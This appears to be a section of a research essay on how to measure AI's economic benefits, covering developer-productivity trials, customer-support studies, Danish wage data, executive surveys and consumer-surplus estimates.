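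For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) recruited 16 developers to complete 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or barred AI use on each one. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterward believed it had saved 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range from 2% to 39%.

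That result describes experts using early 2025 tools on familiar code, and it is out of date as an estimate of what agents can do. METR began a larger trial later that year and reported in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, although both confidence intervals included no effect.

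METR thinks these figures understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, so the remaining tasks were probably the ones where AI helped least. As the tools improve, it becomes harder to find people willing to join the control group. In the first trial, developers misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points, so their enthusiasm is still weak evidence of a return.

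Companies can count pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed didn't rise. This is good evidence that the extra code wasn't mostly broken, but weaker evidence that the firm got twice as much useful software. Developers who knew their output was being watched could have split their work into smaller changes or started on less important ones. Programmers also don't usually reverse a change just because nobody needed it.

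MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

Bottlenecks could explain the gap between activity and releases. Suppose, for illustration, that a release takes 36 hours of writing code and 64 hours of deciding what to build, reviewing changes and fixing problems that the tests missed. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, the total falls from 100 hours to about 77, so the same team can release 30% more software. A modest rise in releases therefore doesn't mean that most of the new code was useless. The figure for downloads is more worrying because it suggests that some of the extra software found few users, although downloads don't capture the value of programs that companies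 write for themselves.

Even though coding has excellent measures of whether a program works, a manager who judged agents by coding activity could credit them with six times the gain that appears in releases and give them too much of the firm's budget.

### Restating the capital claim

A more defensible claim about capital is that AI money goes first to uses where a seller can easily check the result and charge for it, not that it goes mainly to engagement. Time spent on Instagram qualifies because Meta can sell ads beside the posts. Code qualifies because tests make models easier to train and sellers can easily bill for the models' work by the token. On this view, investment depends on how well sellers can measure their own returns, even if the buyer's return is nearly as uncertain as an advertiser's.

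Spending on coding can also serve engagement. Meta listed payments for other companies' AI tokens among the main reasons its costs grew in the second quarter of 2026. Li said AI agents were helping Meta's engineers test changes to its feed rankings and had launched more changes than before. Better coding models may therefore make engagement optimization easier, even if their developers have no interest in engagement.

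The growth of coding also doesn't show that it gets too much money. Coding may be the most valuable thing that current models do well. If so, its advantage could shrink as the work gets cheaper. Catalini and colleagues predict that all measurable work will get cheaper, and the $600 million in price reductions may be an early sign of this.

Anthropic's results so far don't show whether work that no program can check is being neglected. The company's office users who don't write code spend little, but Rijo reports that Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work that Anthropic introduced in January 2026, gained users faster than Claude Code had at the same stage.

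## Customer support and office work: benefits that are hard to trace

Most office work is harder to check than code. No program can check whether an email persuaded its reader or a meeting led to a better decision. Customer support is an exception, because support centers log every conversation and many scored their staff's performance long before they had AI.

### A workplace that already kept score

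*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 human support agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large software company. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, and the company's customers were small American businesses. In late 2020 and early 2021, the company gave many of the agents an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The assistant read each chat and suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore.

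Agents received the assistant at different times because each needed a three-hour training session, only two people taught the sessions, and managers avoided pulling a whole team off its chats at once. About 5% of a typical team had the assistant in October 2020, and about 70% had it by January 2021. The staggered rollout let the researchers compare agents who had just received it with colleagues who hadn't, using the same difference-in-differences method as the large study of AI scribes.

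The assistant raised the number of issues an agent resolved per hour by about 15%, or 0.30 from an average of 1.97. Most of the gain appeared in the first month. A cruder comparison gave 24% because the agents who received the assistant were already better than the others. Customers were about as satisfied as before.

The effect varied widely between agents. The least skilled resolved 30% more issues per hour. New agents with the assistant performed as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six. The best agents became slightly faster, but their work got slightly worse. In a field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, the weakest fifth of agents followed the AI's suggestions 39% of the time and the strongest fifth 18%, according to *Generative AI in Action* (2026).

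Novices probably gained most because the assistant had learned from experts. Its developer trained it on past chats labeled with outcomes such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. Training therefore used commercial metrics directly, as it did for Meta's chat characters, but here customers also wanted a quick solution. Top agents followed the suggestions more over time, so they may contribute fewer original solutions for later versions to learn from, a possible loss that the metrics don't capture.

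This workplace had nearly everything needed for good measurement. Computers logged the chats, each chat went to whichever agent was free, and agents worked alone. The company paid them mostly by the hour, so it stood to gain when they resolved more issues. Online shops have similar advantages. In *Generative AI and Firm Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran randomized tests of AI in seven customer-facing parts of a shopping platform with millions of users, and sales rose by between 0% and 16.3%. They could also identify a failure, AI-written titles for search ads, which Columbia Business School reports brought no significant gain.

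Even so, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond had no data on wages or overall hiring, so they can't say who benefited from the extra 15%. In most offices, it is hard to find out who benefits, even when everyone agrees that AI saves time.

### Where half an hour goes

Suppose 40 people in an office each write ten reports in an eight-hour day, and clients pay $100 per report. An AI tool then saves each person 30 minutes a day. Together they could now write about 427 reports a day instead of 400, but the company's revenue depends on whether they write the extra reports and whether clients buy them.

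| What happens to the saved time | Reports a day | Revenue a day | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff write more reports at the old price | 427 | $42,667 | The company |
| Staff write more, but rivals with the same tool force the price down to $93.75 | 427 | $40,000 | Clients |
| Staff check each report more carefully | 400 | $40,000 | Clients, and perhaps the company later |
| Staff take breaks or go home early | 400 | $40,000 | Staff |
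| Staff write more, but managers can approve only 400 a day | 400 | $40,000 | Nobody yet |

Everyone in the office could truthfully say that AI saves them half an hour a day, yet revenue rises in only one of the five cases. The company could instead employ two fewer people, which would show up as lower costs. But the saving is only a sixteenth of each person's working day, so the company can't easily turn it into job cuts, and a small team may have nobody to spare. The bill for the AI tool, by contrast, appears in the accounts every month.

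### Pay and hours in Denmark

Denmark has unusually good data on what workers do with the time they save. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links survey answers from about 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 to official records of their pay and hours. The respondents worked in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, including accounting, teaching and software development.

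About 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Around 30% spent more time on the task the chatbot had sped up, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. Users could give more than one answer. Chatbot use also created work for others. Teachers reported checking homework for AI-written text, and 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot said AI had added to their workload.

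Two years after ChatGPT launched, the pay and hours of chatbot users had changed no differently from those of similar non-users. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. The estimated effects were also close to zero for daily users and for people who reported large benefits.

Chatbots may have produced benefits that these results don't capture. If people fill the saved time with other tasks, their hours won't change, and their employer may keep any profit from the extra work. Company revenue would be a better test, but the financial data available to Humlum and Vestergaard ended in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. The gains may also have been small. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), the estimated average time saving was 3%, or about 14 minutes in an eight-hour day. Today's agents can do much more than the chatbots of 2024, so this figure may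 be too low for current tools.

### Individual gains and company results

*The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), shows the same gap between workers' reported productivity and company results. Eighty percent of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organization's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier.

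A broader survey found even less effect on companies. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues worked with central banks to survey executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of the executives said it had not affected sales per employee over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

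Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked 734 American finance executives about the gap more directly. The executives estimated that AI had raised output per worker in 2025 by about 1.7% at small firms and 2.1% at large ones, but their separate estimates of its effects on revenue and headcount implied a gain of only 0.6%. Because both figures come from the executives' own opinions, the comparison shows that they believe in benefits they haven't yet seen in revenue, but it can't show that those benefits exist.

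Baslandze and colleagues suspect that the gains are delayed, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. A company that adopts a new technology has to train people, redesign jobs and fix mistakes. Suppose AI saves staff 6% of their time in the first year, but they spend 10% of their time learning the tool and rewriting procedures. Output falls by about 4%. If the learning takes only 1% of their time two years later, output is about 5% higher than at the start. On a graph, output per worker dips and then climbs, roughly like the letter J. The dip looks worse than it is because the accounts treat the learning as an ordinary wage cost, although its benefits last for years.

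In Denmark, about a quarter of the new AI-related tasks that workers described involved fitting chatbots into the workplace, which is some evidence of this kind of investment. But a company whose AI tools never become useful would also have high costs and no gains at first. So the J-curve is a good reason not to draw firm conclusions from early results, but it becomes less convincing each year that the gains fail to appear. The flat 37% in the McKinsey survey counts slightly against it, though many companies have only recently begun using agents widely, which may have started a new round of learning.

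### Which departments get the money

If companies prefer measurable returns, their AI budgets should favor departments whose results are easy to count. *The GenAI Divide* found a tilt toward sales and marketing, but the finding relies on a hypothetical $100 and a weak sample. Challapally and colleagues surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and interviewed people from 52 organizations. They warn that spending varied widely, and that manufacturers and health care providers typically put little into sales and marketing.

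The evidence that back offices offer better returns is weaker still. The report lists savings such as $2 million to $10 million a year from ending outsourcing contracts, but not what the AI systems cost, so readers can't calculate a return. One of its back-office successes is a 30% cut in fees to outside creative agencies, which most companies would count as a marketing expense. The report also promotes its research group's framework for connecting AI agents, so its advice on what companies should buy isn't disinterested.

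Larger surveys from 2026 suggest a milder tilt. The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 1,303 people at companies with revenue of at least $50 million and found that departments had spent an average of 12% of their budgets on AI in 2025. In a separate Gartner (2026) survey of marketing chiefs, the share of marketing budgets going to AI was 15.3%. If sales departments spend the same share on AI as marketing departments, the two would need about 39% of all departmental budgets to account for half of AI spending, and 55% to account for the 70% that Challapally and colleagues report in their survey. Few companies are likely to devote that much to sales and marketing. The calculation is rough because it combines averages from different samples, but it suggests that the hypothetical $100 exaggerated the tilt.

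Evidence on which departments get the best returns from AI is mixed. Foundry, a technology publisher, asked companies where AI was paying off. IT came first, with 55% reporting a significant return, followed by finance with 49% and customer service with 48%. Sales and marketing didn't make the top six, which fits the claim that back offices do better. But Baslandze and colleagues found that firms gained the most revenue per worker when they used AI to develop products or reach customers, rather than to cut costs. Revenue per worker understates back-office gains, because a company that cancels an outsourcing contract saves money without raising its revenue or reducing its own headcount.

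Within departments, companies don't always choose the uses with the clearest payoff. In a Gartner survey reported by TechInformed, 54% of top executives said they were pursuing AI to detect cyberattacks, one of the most popular uses in IT. Managing IT equipment and costs was the use most likely to bring a positive return, but it wasn't among the three most popular. A prevented attack doesn't show up in the accounts the way a lower software bill does, but companies evidently fear attacks enough to pay for detection anyway.

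Finance departments seem to fit the capital claim better. O'Bannon (2026), in *45% of CFOs Say Their AI Investments Lean Toward Productivity*, reports that only 20% of finance AI projects lean toward better decisions. A department can measure how long it takes to close the monthly books, but it may need years to find out whether its forecasts led to wiser investments. Departments may also favor faster bookkeeping because that is what current AI does best.

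In Gartner's survey of 1,303 people, about 11% didn't know what their department had spent on AI in 2025. A company that doesn't know what it spent can't calculate a return, even if the results are easy to count. *The GenAI Divide* reports that only 40% of companies said they had bought an official chatbot subscription, but workers at more than 90% of them used personal accounts for their jobs. Some companies therefore benefit from AI use that they don't pay for or know about.

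### What people would need to be paid to give up AI

Some benefits never appear in a company's accounts. When someone uses a free chatbot to understand a medical bill, there is no sale to record. Economists use the term "consumer surplus" for the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. They can estimate it for a free product by asking how much money people would accept to go without it, as they did for Facebook.

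Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked about 2,000 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw one amount, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. The share of people who refuse at each price forms a demand curve, and the area under the curve is the average value per user. It came to $124.50 a month, so the yearly total is

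$124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 months ≈ $172 billion

Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total value of generative AI to its users at $183 billion for July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier by the same method, although the average value per user had fallen slightly since March. Consumers worldwide were expected to pay AI companies only about $14 billion in 2025. An earlier estimate, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), compared $97 billion of consumer surplus in 2024 with about $7 billion of American revenue.

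The totals depend heavily on a minority of users. The median user in March 2026 would have given up AI for about $11 a month. If everyone valued it at that amount, the total would be about $16 billion. But 12% of people refused even $500. Counted at exactly $500 each, they account for $60 of the average, nearly half. If they would actually have accepted $100, the average would fall to about $76 and the total to about $106 billion. If they would have required $1,000, the total would be about $255 billion.

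The deal in the survey was hypothetical, unlike in the Facebook experiments, so respondents could refuse $500 without giving up any real money. Nearly half of them also used AI for work, so part of the value they reported may come from doing their jobs faster, which could benefit their employers too.

The method also counts dependence as a benefit. Someone who feels unable to cope without a chatbot will demand a large payment to give it up, whether or not the chatbot has improved their life. Regular users placed a higher value on AI than infrequent ones, which could reflect usefulness, habit or both. Fear of being the only one without AI may also raise the amount people ask for, as a similar fear did with TikTok.

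Even with generous allowances for these problems, the benefit to users could easily be several times what they pay. Companies haven't necessarily neglected that benefit, since they gave chatbots away long before they could earn much from most users.

Some of the value at home may be free time. *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home*, an article by one of the researchers behind a study of household internet use, reports that people who adopted ChatGPT spent a larger share of their online time on leisure. If they finished their online chores faster, that is a real gain, but no company has a reason to record it.

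### Hidden benefits or small ones

Companies may spend little on uses with diffuse benefits because the benefits are small or uncertain, in which case better measurement wouldn't change much. When Baslandze and colleagues asked firms why they hadn't invested in AI, the main reasons were immature technology, untrained staff, privacy and doubts about what AI could do, not difficulty in measuring returns. But the explanations overlap, because a company that can't measure AI's effects has good reason to doubt its capabilities.

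The small amounts that companies spend make the puzzle harder. The median American firm in that survey expected to spend $258 to $357 per employee on AI in 2026, depending on its size. If AI saves 3% of working time, as in the earlier Danish estimate, someone who works 1,800 hours a year gets back 54 hours. At $40 an hour, that time is worth $2,160, at least six times the cost. Either companies are passing up a very good investment, or much of the saved time is worth far less to them than what they pay for it. The office example shows how the second could be true.

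An experiment could separate the two explanations by randomizing which departments are measured closely. A group of companies would give every department the same AI tools, but carefully track quality, delays and staff turnover in only a randomly chosen half. If large benefits had been going unnoticed, the tracked departments should find them and get bigger AI budgets. If the benefits were small, the tracking would confirm that, and those budgets would stay the same or shrink. Hospitals' reluctance to spend more on AI scribes without rigorous evidence hints that measurement affects spending.

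Danish data could answer this without a new experiment. Humlum and Vestergaard know which workplaces were encouraging staff to use chatbots in 2024. Once they can link those workplaces to company finances for later years, they can check whether revenue per worker grew faster there than at similar workplaces. If it did, the benefits were real but delayed, as the J-curve predicts. If it didn't, the gains may have been too small to matter to the companies, or may have gone to customers and staff. The researchers would therefore also need data on prices, quality and working conditions.
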